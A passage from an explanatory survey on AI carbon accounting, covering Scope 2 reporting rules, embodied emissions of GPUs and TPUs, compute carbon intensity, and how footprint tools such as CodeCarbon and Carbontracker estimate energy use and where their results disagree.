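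In July 2026 the board that oversees the standard asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches, to reflect different theories of how clean power purchases help. Hourly matching therefore remains under consideration but has not been adopted. The revision keeps the location-based method, but the proposal would require organisations to use the free, public intensity figures that are most precise by place and time. Respondents were divided on this too, and some pointed out that organisations on the same grid could still report from different data, as the comparison of Electricity Maps and Wattnet shows.

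The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. It will still require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

The new Scope 2 rules will be part of a single corporate standard that GHG Protocol is writing with ISO, the international standards body. A public consultation on the draft is due in the second quarter of 2027, and publication in the last quarter of 2028. Until then, the 2015 guidance applies. It requires a company that trains a model in Iowa to report the emissions from its electricity twice, once using the grid average and once net of clean power purchases.

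## Emissions from making the hardware

Clean electricity cuts the emissions from running a chip but not those from making it. Manufacturing, transport and disposal also release greenhouse gases, mostly before the chip is first used. The worked example in the first section left out these embodied emissions, which would add from about 2.5% to more than 100% to the example's footprint, depending on the grid and how much of the equipment is included.

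### Where the emissions arise

Researchers add up embodied emissions with a life-cycle assessment, a standardised count of a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Many assessments stop when the product leaves the factory, leaving out delivery, use and disposal.

Nvidia has published assessments of this kind for boards that carry eight GPUs. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg of CO2e for the board, or 164 kg per GPU. The figure for the newer B200 board is 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU. The largest source of these emissions is high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor). It accounts for 42% of the H100 board's emissions and 49% of the B200 board's, whose GPUs have 180 GB each instead of 80. Processors and other chips account for 25% on the H100 board and 28% on the B200 board, and cooling parts for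 18% and 12%.

The memory figure is both large and uncertain. Nvidia's numbers work out at about 0.85 kg per gigabyte for the H100, or 68 kg for all its memory. *EcoServe* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.24 to 0.28 kg per gigabyte for similar memory, which would give about 20 kg. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses 1.84 kg per gigabyte, which would give about 147 kg. The highest estimate is probably too high for recent chips, because it assumes the storage density of memory made between 2015 and 2021. Nvidia is better placed than outsiders to know, but it hasn't released the data behind its figure.

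*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the carbon footprint of an Nvidia A100 from a teardown, in which the researchers measured its pieces of silicon and dissolved samples in acid to identify the metals in them. The estimate is 127.6 kg up to the factory gate, 82% of it from the processor and its memory. Air freight and disposal raise the total to 141 kg. An earlier footprint of the language model BLOOM used 150 kg per A100, a placeholder described as "arbitrary" in its original source. The two totals are close partly by luck, since the result for the processor and memory changed by about 50% when Falk and colleagues switched to another database of chip manufacturing.

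Manufacturing faults add to the total. A modern GPU package joins many pieces of silicon, and a failure during assembly can ruin all of them. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that each attachment succeeds 99% of the time. At that rate, about 82% of packages with 20 pieces would be assembled successfully, so each working package would account for the emissions of making about 1.2 packages.

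### Google's TPUs and the rest of the server

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assessed five of Google's TPUs from raw materials to disposal, using the company's own data on chip sizes, factory yields and suppliers. Each figure in the table covers one chip and its share of the machine and building.

| Chip and year of deployment | TPU | Host server | Building | Total embodied |
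|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 208 kg | 119 kg | 59 kg | 386 kg |
| v5e (2023) | 238 kg | 106 kg | 59 kg | 402 kg |
| v6e (2024) | 323 kg | 260 kg | 109 kg | 692 kg |
| v4 (2020) | 366 kg | 210 kg | 117 kg | 693 kg |
| v5p (2023) | 585 kg | 299 kg | 218 kg | 1,101 kg |

The TPU and host figures include emissions from delivery, which can be substantial because chips travel by air. For a machine with eight v5e chips, manufacturing emits 2,277 kg and transport another 471 kg. Schneider and colleagues spread the emissions from constructing a data centre over 20 years and divide them among its machines by electricity use. Recycling the metal could offset up to 4% of embodied emissions, but they don't deduct this from their figures.

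The host server accounts for 31% to 45% of the emissions from making and delivering these machines. Li and colleagues put the host's share at over half for typical GPU servers, mostly because of the mainboard, memory and storage. GPUs draw most of the electricity, so measuring only power understates the host's importance. For the French supercomputer Jean Zay, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives 1,400 kg for each host and 164 kg for each of its four H100s, which makes the host's share 68%.

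These shares differ partly because the servers differ. A host with eight accelerators divides its emissions among twice as many chips as a host with four. The share also depends on the memory estimates. Li and colleagues' figure for high-bandwidth memory is about a third of Nvidia's, and a higher figure would reduce the host's share unless their figure for the host's ordinary memory is also too low. "Over half" is therefore plausible for a GPU server with plenty of memory and storage, but the share varies.

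### Dividing the emissions among experiments

The last term of the footprint formula, an experiment's share of the embodied emissions, is calculated from hours of use:

experiment's share = device emissions × hours used ÷ lifetime hours

Falk and colleagues divide a GPU's manufacturing emissions by its working hours, which are its lifetime hours multiplied by its utilisation (the fraction of its life it spends working). The more time a GPU sits idle, the more emissions are assigned to each working hour. An A100 that works without a break for three years provides 26,280 hours, so its 141 kg of manufacturing emissions comes to 5.4 g per GPU-hour.

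| Lifetime | Utilisation | Embodied emissions per GPU-hour (A100, 141 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 16.1 g |
| 3 years | 100% | 5.4 g |
| 3 years | 50% | 10.7 g |
| 4 years | 100% | 4.0 g |
| 6 years | 85% | 3.2 g |

The hardware's lifetime is a forecast, and published assumptions vary more than threefold. Falk and colleagues chose three years after reviewing failure data from computing clusters, Google assumes six, and the Jean Zay assessment assumes ten. Heavily used chips may not last as long, because constant heat wears them out sooner. If an operator plans for six years and scraps the chip after three, half of its embodied emissions are never counted in any experiment's footprint.

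The A100 rate covers only the GPU. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, assessed Kuma, a cluster at the Swiss university EPFL, including its servers, network, storage and spare parts. The cluster's embodied emissions came to 387.2 tonnes, or 1,210 kg for each of its 320 H100s. That is 23 g per GPU-hour over six years of constant use, or about 34 g over four. If Nvidia's figure of 164 kg per H100 is right, the GPUs account for only about 14% of the total.

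### The worked example with hardware included

The fine-tuning run in the first section used eight GPUs for 36 hours (288 GPU-hours) and consumed 103.7 kWh. The next table adds embodied emissions at the A100 rate and at the Kuma rate.

| Hardware counted | Embodied emissions | Total at 50 g/kWh | Total at 600 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 kg | 62.2 kg |
| GPUs only (5.4 g per GPU-hour) | 1.6 kg | 6.7 kg (23% embodied) | 63.8 kg (2% embodied) |
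| Whole cluster (23 g per GPU-hour) | 6.6 kg | 11.8 kg (56% embodied) | 68.8 kg (10% embodied) |

Making the hardware adds little to a run's total emissions on the carbon-intensive grid, but can account for more than half of them on the clean grid. Moving the run to the clean grid cuts its emissions twelvefold counting only electricity, but about sixfold including the emissions from making the whole cluster.

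Real training runs show a similar spread. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the footprints of 234 models, just over half of them language models. The embodied share ranged from 12% to 58%, with a median of 23%, and varied mainly with the carbon intensity of the country's electricity.

Embodied emissions can also change the best power cap. Richart and colleagues ran a standard supercomputing benchmark on Kuma and found that a cap of 450 watts gave the most work per kilowatt-hour. When they included emissions from making the hardware, 500 watts gave the most work per gram of CO2e at Switzerland's grid intensity of 57 g/kWh. The higher cap uses more electricity, but the job finishes sooner and so uses less of the cluster's lifetime. At 400 g/kWh, the best cap moved back towards 450 watts. The benchmark solves a large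 system of equations, so the best settings for a language model may differ.

### Compute carbon intensity

A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so emissions per GPU-hour are a poor way to compare generations. Schneider and colleagues therefore defined compute carbon intensity (CCI), the grams of CO2e emitted for every 10^18 arithmetic operations a chip performs, counting both embodied emissions and those from electricity. They measured power and operations across Google's working TPUs in 2024 and assumed a six-year life. The electricity emissions in this table are market-based.

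| Chip | Embodied CCI | Electricity CCI | Total CCI | Electricity per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 114 g | 346 g | 460 g | 2.53 kWh |
| v5e | 103 g | 295 g | 398 g | 2.16 kWh |
| v6e | 38 g | 118 g | 156 g | 0.86 kWh |
| v4 | 79 g | 263 g | 342 g | 1.93 kWh |
| v5p | 58 g | 225 g | 283 g | 1.65 kWh |

Multiplying CCI by the number of operations gives a rough footprint. Training GPT-3 takes about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so on v5p chips it would emit about 89 tonnes, of which 18 are embodied emissions from the hardware. A v6e chip has 72% more embodied emissions than a v5e, but its peak speed is 4.7 times higher, so its embodied emissions per operation are much lower.

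CCI also depends on how an operator runs its machines. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report that the v5e's total CCI fell from 398 to 228 g in 15 months, mainly because average utilisation rose by 72%. CCI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so switching to less precise arithmetic can lower CCI by more than it lowers a job's emissions.

Figures from different companies can't be compared without checking which operations they count. Nvidia gives an embodied intensity of 0.66 g per 10^18 operations for the H100 board and 0.50 g for the B200, while Google's figures are more than 50 times as high. Nvidia's figures match what its boards would achieve if they ran continuously at their rated peak for about four years, and that peak includes the speedup from a feature that skips multiplications by zero. Google counts the operations its chips actually performed,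 and includes the host server and the building. Nvidia's figures may fairly show a 24% improvement from the H100 to the B200, but neither can be used to estimate an experiment's footprint.

### How electricity accounting changes the embodied share

The carbon intensity used to calculate a TPU's emissions from electricity affects the share of its total emissions that is embodied, though not the embodied amount. Schneider and colleagues calculated the lifetime emissions from electricity in four ways for a v6e chip, which has 692 kg of embodied emissions.

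| Method of counting electricity | Carbon intensity | Lifetime emissions from electricity | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 g/kWh | 5,759 kg | 11% |
| Clean power matched hour by hour | 212 g/kWh | 3,305 kg | 17% |
| Market-based | 135 g/kWh | 2,141 kg | 24% |
| Hypothetical 90% clean power, matched hour by hour | 31 g/kWh | 509 kg | 58% |

The first three rows use Google's worldwide figures for 2023. Manufacturing can therefore account for a quarter of the chips' footprint when a company reports market-based emissions, but only a tenth for the same chips when it reports location-based emissions.

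Huang and Patterson found that Ironwood, the successor to the v5p, had a total CCI about 3.7 times lower than the v5p's in January 2026. The same split appears in Ironwood's embodied share, which Jouppi and colleagues put at about 23% with market-based accounting and 8% with location-based accounting. They also recalculated the emissions from training GPT-3 on v5p chips as 83 tonnes, misprinted in the paper as 83 million tonnes. On Ironwood, the figure would be about 22 tonnes.

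### Replacing old chips or keeping them

The emissions from making an existing chip have already happened, so only its future electricity matters to the decision. A new chip saves electricity but adds its own embodied emissions. Replacement reduces emissions if the grid's carbon intensity is above

break-even carbon intensity = embodied CCI of the new chip ÷ (old chip's kWh per 10^18 operations − new chip's)

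By Google's figures, replacing a v5e with a v6e would reduce emissions where the grid's carbon intensity is above 38 ÷ (2.16 − 0.86), or about 29 g/kWh. That is below even the 2025 average for France, so replacement would reduce emissions almost everywhere. For replacing a v4 with a v5p, the threshold is 58 ÷ (1.93 − 1.65), or about 207 g/kWh. Replacement would then raise emissions at the European Union's average of 170 g/kWh and lower them at the world average of 435. Marginal carbon intensity is a better guide to this decision than these averages, and it can be far higher.

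These thresholds assume that the new chip works for six years at the fleet's usual load. They double if the chip lasts only three years, and they also rise if it saves less on a particular job than across the whole fleet. Schneider and colleagues ran two fine-tuning jobs on both v5e and v6e machines. Emissions per training step were 27% and 39% lower on v6e, compared with a 61% fall in fleet-wide CCI. Based on the power and times they measured, the break-even for these jobs is roughly 55 to 75 g/kWh. On the example's grid at 50 g/kWh, keeping the old chips would be slightly better, but at 600 g/kWh replacing them would be much better.

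New chips also save no emissions if they add capacity while the old ones keep running. Morand and colleagues found that the energy used to train models rose exponentially over the past decade even as chips became more efficient. A lower CCI has therefore not kept total emissions down, though the finding doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth in energy use.

Old chips are most useful where electricity is clean. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on $60 second-hand GPUs, counts only the emissions from their electricity, because it assumes the first owner has already accounted for those from manufacturing. That is reasonable if the first owner counted all of them. But used GPUs need enough electricity per answer that their carbon advantage can disappear on a coal-heavy grid.

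An operator can also replace the accelerators and keep the host servers. Li and colleagues estimate that keeping hosts longer while selectively upgrading GPUs could cut a language model service's total emissions by about 41%, compared with a design chosen only for speed. The estimate comes from modelling, and the saving depends on the host's large share of embodied emissions and on old hosts keeping up with new GPUs.

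### Impacts other than carbon

Carbon is a poor guide to the other damage done by making chips. For training BLOOM in France, Falk and colleagues attribute 13% or less of the GPUs' climate impact to manufacturing, but 85% of the depletion of metals and minerals and over 99% of the cancer-related toxicity. Much of this comes from the A100's heatsink, which is 98% copper. Chip factories also use large amounts of water, often in drought-prone regions. Running the data centre on cleaner electricity doesn't reduce these impacts, but using the hardware for longer does.

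## How the measurement tools work

Most researchers calculate a footprint with a tool that fills in the formula from the first section. The tools differ mainly in where they get each number. *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (Pathania, Bamby et al., 2025) compares 21 of them. Some read sensors while a job runs, and others estimate power from a description of the job. A third group, mostly cloud companies' dashboards, gives a result without disclosing the calculation.

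The most direct method, which needs no software, is to put a power meter between the wall socket and the computer to record everything the machine draws. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, used external measurements to check two of the tools below. But meters are impractical for most NLP work. InExtenso (2024), a French research project, points out in a tutorial that a meter can't easily separate one program's electricity use from the rest, and a customer who rents a cloud server can't attach one.

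### Calculators

A calculator is an online form. ML CO2 Impact, the tool by Lacoste and colleagues that Strubell and colleagues recommended in 2020, takes the processor type, the hours used, the cloud provider and the region. It looks up the processor's TDP and the region's carbon intensity, then multiplies:

emissions = processor-hours × TDP × carbon intensity

Dodge and colleagues recorded a BERT pretraining run that used eight V100 GPUs for 36 hours, or 288 GPU-hours. At the V100's TDP of 300 watts, that comes to 86.4 kWh, which produces 30.2 kg of CO2e on a grid that emits 350 g/kWh.

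The sensors in those GPUs recorded only 37.3 kWh, because the chips averaged 130 watts. The calculator's estimate of 86.4 kWh is more than double that, but it leaves out the rest of the server and the building. Multiplying 37.3 kWh by the factors Morrison and colleagues used, 1.74 for the server and 1.2 for the building (PUE), gives 78 kWh, so the two errors nearly cancel for this run. They wouldn't cancel for a job that kept its GPUs at 300 watts, where the same factors would give 180 kWh and the calculator would still give 86.4 kWh.

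Green Algorithms, a calculator for any kind of scientific computing, has more fields. They include the memory, the PUE, the fraction of the processors' capacity that the job used, and the number of times it ran:

energy = hours × (processors × TDP × fraction used + memory power) × PUE × number of runs

Entering 43% as the fraction lowers the estimate for the GPU part of the BERT run to 37 kWh, the measured figure. A user who doesn't know the fraction and enters 100% gets 86.4 kWh again. The number of runs can matter more than the fraction, since a researcher who tried 30 settings before the final run has to multiply the estimate by about 30.

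Version 3.0 of the Green Algorithms tool added a page with separate forms for training and querying a model, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of green-algorithms-tool*. It also updated the default PUE to a 2024 estimate but kept the old carbon intensity values because the data supplier had changed its terms.

A researcher can use a calculator without running the experiment, either to compare regions beforehand or to estimate the footprint of somebody else's published model.

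### Software trackers

A software tracker is a program that runs alongside the experiment and reads sensors in the chips. The best-known trackers for machine learning, experiment-impact-tracker, Carbontracker and CodeCarbon, all rely on two interfaces. Nvidia's NVML library reports the electricity use of each GPU, and RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) reports the electricity use of Intel processors and, on recent versions of Linux, AMD processors.

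CodeCarbon shows how such a tool works. The user adds a few lines to a Python program, or puts a short command in front of the one that starts the job. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the tracker then goes through these steps:

1. It detects the hardware and picks a power source for each component.
2. Every 15 seconds it reads the energy counters in the GPUs and processors and subtracts the previous reading. If a GPU's counter has risen by 4,500 joules, the GPU has used 0.00125 kWh and averaged 300 watts.
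3. It adds an estimate for the memory, which rarely has a sensor.
4. It multiplies the energy by PUE, which is 1.0 unless the user enters another value.
5. It looks up the carbon intensity for the machine's location and multiplies again.

An energy counter runs continuously, so a tracker that reads it doesn't miss short bursts of work between readings. Nvidia GPUs older than the V100 generation have no such counter, so CodeCarbon samples their power every second instead. Carbontracker, as described in 2020, also samples power, and its default interval is now 10 seconds. At that rate, a 36-hour run yields about 13,000 samples, plenty for a good average, but a one-minute job yields only six.

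### What trackers fill in with constants

Trackers often can't read the processor's counters. Since a security fix, Linux lets only administrators read them by default, and most virtual machines, the usual form in which cloud companies rent out servers, don't have them at all. CodeCarbon then estimates the processor's power from its TDP and from how busy it is:

processor power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

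By this formula, a processor at half load would draw 21% of its TDP. CodeCarbon also has a "process mode", which counts only the job's own share of the processor and memory. The formula in that mode is linear, so a job that fills half the cores is assigned 50% of TDP. CodeCarbon's documentation describes the numbers in both formulas as plausible defaults with no published source. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the estimates range from 60% below to 190% above RAPL readings. Carbontracker's fallback in virtual machines is to assume half of the processor's TDP, according to its documentation.

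CodeCarbon has no fallback for GPUs. If it can't find a supported sensor library, it counts GPU energy use as zero, so the total leaves out the component that usually draws the most power.

CodeCarbon 2 assumed that memory uses 3 watts for every 8 GB, so a server with a terabyte of memory came to 384 watts. CodeCarbon 3 estimates the number of memory modules and assigns up to 5 watts to each, which gives 38 watts for the same server. Over the 36 hours of the BERT run, the difference is 12.5 kWh, a third of what the GPUs used. Many people still run version 2. According to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *codecarbon* (2026), release 2.7.1 from September 2024 made up 30% of downloads in the latest quarter, more than any other release. The count includes automated downloads by other software, so the share of researchers using it may be smaller. Even so, a footprint "measured with CodeCarbon"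 is hard to interpret without the version number.

CodeCarbon doesn't count disks, network equipment or cooling, and the RAPL sensors don't measure fans or power supply losses. On the server that Luo and colleagues metered, fans, power conversion and smaller parts took 19% of the electricity. Leaving out network traffic is harmless for a job on one machine, but training a large language model involves constant traffic between machines. Cumulator, a lesser-known tracker, does count data transfer, using a fixed amount of energy per byte.

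### Shared machines

When several jobs share a server, a tracker has to divide the electricity among them or assign all of it to one. experiment-impact-tracker divides it by measuring how much of the processor and GPU each program uses. CodeCarbon's process mode divides the electricity used by the processor and memory, but counts all of the GPU's. If two researchers share a GPU and both run CodeCarbon, each will therefore report all of the GPU's electricity, and it will be counted twice in their combined footprint.

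Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) argue in *Carbontracker* that users should be accountable for all the power a reserved machine draws, including idle power, because the machine wouldn't have to exist if nobody reserved it. They add that software can't measure idle power separately. The argument is sound for a machine that one person has reserved, as the Software Carbon Intensity specification also assumes. It is weaker for a laboratory server that stays on for many users, because one small job adds little to the idle draw.

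### From kilowatt-hours to emissions

CodeCarbon takes carbon intensity from the first of these sources that is available:

1. a value the user has entered
2. the provider's own figure for the cloud region
3. live data from Electricity Maps, if the user has an access key
4. an average for the state, province or market zone, in six countries including the United States and China
5. a national average
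6. a world average of 475 g/kWh

Among the large cloud companies, only Google publishes carbon intensity by region, so regional figures from the provider aren't available for jobs on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers. Regional averages matter a lot in the United States, where CodeCarbon's figures range from 24 g/kWh in Vermont to 893 in West Virginia, compared with a national average of 350.

CodeCarbon's output file doesn't record the source of the carbon intensity figure, so a calculation from live data looks the same as one from the world average. Only the warnings in the startup log show which was used. If CodeCarbon failed to find the location of a job in France, it would use the world average of 475 g/kWh instead of a national average near 32, and the footprint would be about 15 times too high. The world average is also out of date, since the IEA's figure for 2025 is 435, though the IEA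 counts only carbon dioxide.

Carbontracker finds the machine's location from its internet address and takes live carbon intensity data from Electricity Maps if the user has a key. Otherwise, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of carbontracker*, it uses a national average and notes this in its log. The 2020 version had live data only for Denmark and Great Britain. experiment-impact-tracker gets live data for California directly from the state's grid operator, according to OECD's *Experiment Impact Tracker*. Anthony and colleagues leave out offsets and renewable energy certificates so that nobody can lower a reported footprint by buying them.

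CodeCarbon assumes a PUE of 1.0, which is too low for any data centre because it implies that no electricity goes to cooling. Carbontracker multiplies energy use by the global average PUE from Uptime Institute, which is too high for a laptop or for one of Google's data centres. Carbontracker's developers have changed that default from 1.58 to 1.67, then to 1.55, and have updated it again since.

These defaults alone can change the estimate for the BERT run. If the server has a terabyte of memory and two processors with a TDP of 200 watts each, running at half load, then by CodeCarbon's formulas the processors and memory add 123 watts, or 4.4 kWh over 36 hours, to the GPUs' 37.3 kWh.

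| PUE | Carbon intensity | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 350 g/kWh (US average) | 41.7 kWh | 14.6 kg |
| 1.0 | 475 g/kWh (world average) | 41.7 kWh | 19.8 kg |
| 1.55 | 350 g/kWh (US average) | 64.7 kWh | 22.6 kg |
| 1.55 | 475 g/kWh (world average) | 64.7 kWh | 30.7 kg |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, and all four come from the same sensor readings.

### Predicting a run from its first epoch

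Carbontracker can also predict a training run's total footprint shortly after the run begins. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and most training consists of many nearly identical epochs. The tool measures the first epoch, multiplies its energy and time by the number of epochs, and then multiplies the predicted energy by a forecast of carbon intensity for the hours ahead. Users can set it to pause after the prediction until they confirm that training should continue.

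Anthony and colleagues print the output of a 100-epoch run in Copenhagen:

| | Predicted after one epoch | Measured at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 h 54 min 54 s | 1 h 55 min 55 s |
| Energy | 1.160 kWh | 1.334 kWh |
| Carbon intensity | 54.1 g/kWh | 58.3 g/kWh |
| Emissions | 62.7 g | 77.7 g |

The predicted time was almost exactly right, but the predicted energy was 13% too low and the predicted carbon intensity 7% too low, which made the predicted emissions 19% too low. The first epoch often uses less energy than later ones, which would explain the low energy prediction. Across the models tested, all of which analysed medical images, the energy predictions were off by 4.9% to 19.1%.

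Carbontracker's epoch-based method suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. Large language models often see most of their training text only once, so one epoch is the whole run. A researcher could still use Carbontracker by marking every thousand training steps as an "epoch", since the tool only requires the start and end of each repeated block to be marked.

### Estimates before training starts

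A predictive model needs no run at all, because it starts from the number of arithmetic operations that training will take. Anthony and colleagues made a simple estimate of this kind for GPT-3:

- 3.14 × 10^23 operations ÷ 130 trillion operations per second = 27,956 GPU-days on a V100
- 27,956 GPU-days × 24 hours × 250 watts × a PUE of 1.125 = 188,700 kWh
- 188,700 kWh × 449 g/kWh = 84.7 tonnes of CO2e

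The first step is the weak one because it assumes that the GPUs run at their peak speed throughout. With the figures Patterson and colleagues reported for GPT-3, 20% of peak speed and 330 watts, the energy is 6.6 times higher, about 1.25 million kWh.

LLMCarbon, a predictive model from 2023, tries to avoid this mistake by estimating how efficiently a given number of chips will work together. It uses descriptions of the language model, hardware and data centre to estimate the number of operations and the training time, converts these into operational emissions, and adds a share of the chips' embodied emissions. Developers can compare designs before paying for any of them, but the accuracy of the results depends on how well the efficiency estimate fits the hardware.

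### Models behind an API

Many NLP experiments now send requests through an API (an interface between programs) to models that run on another company's servers. A tracker on the researcher's own computer would record only the electricity that computer used while waiting for the reply.

EcoLogits is a Python library that estimates the energy use and emissions of remote models. It works alongside the provider's own library and attaches an estimate to each reply. CodeCarbon's developers, who recommend EcoLogits for remote models, say its inputs are the model's name, the number of tokens and the time the reply took. It converts these with a life-cycle model, so it can also count hardware manufacturing.

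EcoLogits has to assume what hardware the provider uses and how many requests share it. On the server that Luo and colleagues metered, for example, a 500-token reply would have used 0.41 watt-hours under a light load of requests and 0.13 under a heavy one. Users cannot tell directly from a reply which load applied. The estimate also depends on the model's size, which companies rarely publish for commercial models, so it is more useful for comparing two prompts to the same model than as a footprint to report.

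### Cloud dashboards

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each give cloud customers a dashboard of the emissions from their past use. Amazon's Customer Carbon Footprint Tool breaks these emissions down by month, service and geography. The provider has better information than any outsider because it owns the meters and the purchasing contracts. But customers can't fully check the calculation, and monthly totals for a service don't isolate one experiment unless it ran in its own account.

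Dashboard figures can also change after publication. In April 2026 Amazon moved to version 3.0.1 of its method, then recalculated and republished its 2025 data, according to AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool Release Notes* (2026). Researchers who cite a dashboard should therefore give the date and the method version.

Cloud Carbon Footprint is an open-source alternative with a published method. It reads the customer's usage records from any of the three companies, multiplies them by energy coefficients, the provider's PUE and a grid factor, then adds embodied emissions. If the records don't show how busy the processors were, it uses a default of 50%. Its storage coefficients follow the method of Cloud Jewels, a project by the online marketplace Etsy, which estimated that solid-state storage uses 1.52 watt-hours per terabyte-hour. At that rate, keeping a terabyte of training data for 30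 days would use 1.1 kWh, which is small compared with the energy used by almost any training run.

### The main tools compared

| Tool | Power source | Default PUE | Carbon intensity | Emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | TDP | not an input | provider's region | electricity |
| Green Algorithms 3.0 | TDP × fraction used | 2024 estimate | average for the location | electricity |
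| Carbontracker 2.4.5 (May 2026) | NVML and RAPL, or half of processor TDP | global average | Electricity Maps, or national average | electricity |
| CodeCarbon 3.3.3 (November 2026) | NVML and RAPL, or processor TDP and load | 1.0 | live, regional, national or world average | electricity |
| Cloud Carbon Footprint | usage records × coefficients | provider's figure | grid factor | electricity and hardware |

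The four job-specific tools all leave out emissions from manufacturing the hardware. Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers usually study the production and disposal of accelerators with life-cycle assessments rather than software tools. CodeCarbon users who want a fuller footprint have to add the embodied emissions separately.

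### Software Carbon Intensity

The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) formula does include it. SCI is a scoring rule that other tools can apply:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R

E is the energy in kilowatt-hours, I is the carbon intensity and M is the software's share of embodied emissions, as in the full footprint formula. R is the functional unit for which the score is calculated, such as a user, a request or a training run.

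For the eight-GPU fine-tuning run in the first section, E is 103.7 kWh. On the grid at 50 g/kWh, E × I is 5.2 kg, and M is 6.6 kg using the whole-cluster estimate of embodied emissions. If the run processed a billion tokens and R is a million tokens, the score is 11.8 g per million tokens. On the grid at 600 g/kWh, the score is 68.8 g.

SCI is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031. The engineering handbook chapter *Green Computing (Carbon-Aware Scheduling, PUE, Sustainable Systems)* points out that buying offsets doesn't improve the score. Only using less energy, cleaner electricity or less hardware does. The foundation has also worked on a version for AI systems, SCI for AI.

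Because users can choose the unit R, the SCI formula works for many kinds of software, but its scores are harder to compare. A score per token can't be compared with a score per user. A model that writes long answers may also score better per token than one that answers briefly and emits less per question. Like CCI, SCI is a rate, so it can fall while total emissions rise.

Some programs report an SCI without the M term. *Energy and Carbon Tracking*, the manual for bio-pype, a program for running biological data analyses, gives an example in which processing 30.32 GB of data uses 0.456 kWh at 280 g/kWh and so emits 127.68 g. The program prints a score of 4.21 g per gigabyte, which is 127.68 divided by 30.32 with nothing added for hardware. On a clean grid, where manufacturing can account for more than half of a run's emissions, such a score could be less than half of the full one.

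## How accurate the tools are and how far they disagree

Running several tools on the same experiment shows only how far they disagree. To find out which is most accurate, researchers need a power meter or figures from whoever owns the machines.

### Six tools on the same runs

Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the carbon footprint of NLP methods*, trained two models for named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and other things in text) on French news and medical texts. They trained both models on a laboratory server with GTX 1080 Ti GPUs and again on a shared computing facility with V100s, and assessed each run with six tools. The next table shows the results for the longest run, which took 2 hours 44 minutes on the laboratory server. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

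| Tool | Energy | Emissions | Implied carbon intensity | Emissions at 31 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Usage | 0.001 kWh | 0.5 g | 424 g/kWh | 0.04 g |
| experiment-impact-tracker | 1.40 kWh | 78 g | 56 g/kWh | 43 g |
| Carbontracker | 0.81 kWh | 238 g | 294 g/kWh | 25 g |
| ML CO2 Impact | 0.68 kWh | 290 g | 426 g/kWh | 21 g |
| Cumulator | not given | 302 g | | |
| Green Algorithms | 1.38 kWh | 350 g | 254 g/kWh | 43 g |

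The lowest figure, 0.001 kWh, is an error. Bannour and colleagues suspected that a bug made Energy Usage, a Python package, leave out the GPU, and they reported it to the developers. But the GPU can't be the only thing missing, because 0.001 kWh over that time averages less than half a watt, far below what a working processor draws.

The other tools that report energy give readings from 0.68 to 1.40 kWh, a factor of two. The carbon intensities they use for French electricity differ much more. Carbontracker used an average for the whole European Union, and ML CO2 Impact used its default of 432 g/kWh, while the live figure for France at the time was 31 g/kWh. Multiplying each of the four energy readings by the French figure gives between 21 and 43 g, so most of the difference between the tools' emissions estimates comes from carbon intensity.

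According to the paper, the Green Algorithms calculator used 39 g/kWh for France, but its results imply 254 g/kWh on the server and 253 g/kWh on the shared facility. Someone may have left the online form set to another country. At 39 g/kWh, the server run would come to 54 g, and Green Algorithms would go from the highest result in the table to the second lowest, above Energy Usage.

The energy figures differ partly because the tools multiply different things. ML CO2 Impact's 0.68 kWh is only the GPU's TDP of 250 watts multiplied by the running time, while Carbontracker and Green Algorithms also apply a PUE of 1.67 and experiment-impact-tracker one of 1.58. Removing the PUE doesn't bring the figures closer together, as they then range from 0.48 to 0.89 kWh. The two extremes come from Carbontracker and experiment-impact-tracker, which read the same kinds of sensor. Bannour and colleagues say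 these two tools give similar results, but the energy readings for this run don't support that.

Users can add errors of their own. ML CO2 Impact didn't list the facility's version of the V100, so Bannour and colleagues chose the nearest one, whose TDP is 300 watts instead of 250. That raised the estimate by a fifth. Some of the shortest runs, which took only two or three minutes, came out at 0 g.

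The tools' estimates agreed better on which machine was cleaner. For the longest run, every tool except Energy Usage estimated emissions 14% to 38% lower on the shared facility than on the laboratory server. A researcher who only needs to choose the cleaner of two machines can therefore often get the right answer from a tool whose totals are badly wrong.

### Checks against a meter at the wall

Fischer plugged a workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU into an ordinary energy meter and filmed its display to record the readings. The tests covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, with between 2 million and 23 billion parameters. Each language model answered random prompts for 15 minutes, and each classifier labelled images for two minutes. Fischer compared the meter readings with CodeCarbon's figures and with a calculator-style estimate, which multiplied the running time by a fixed 300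 watts.

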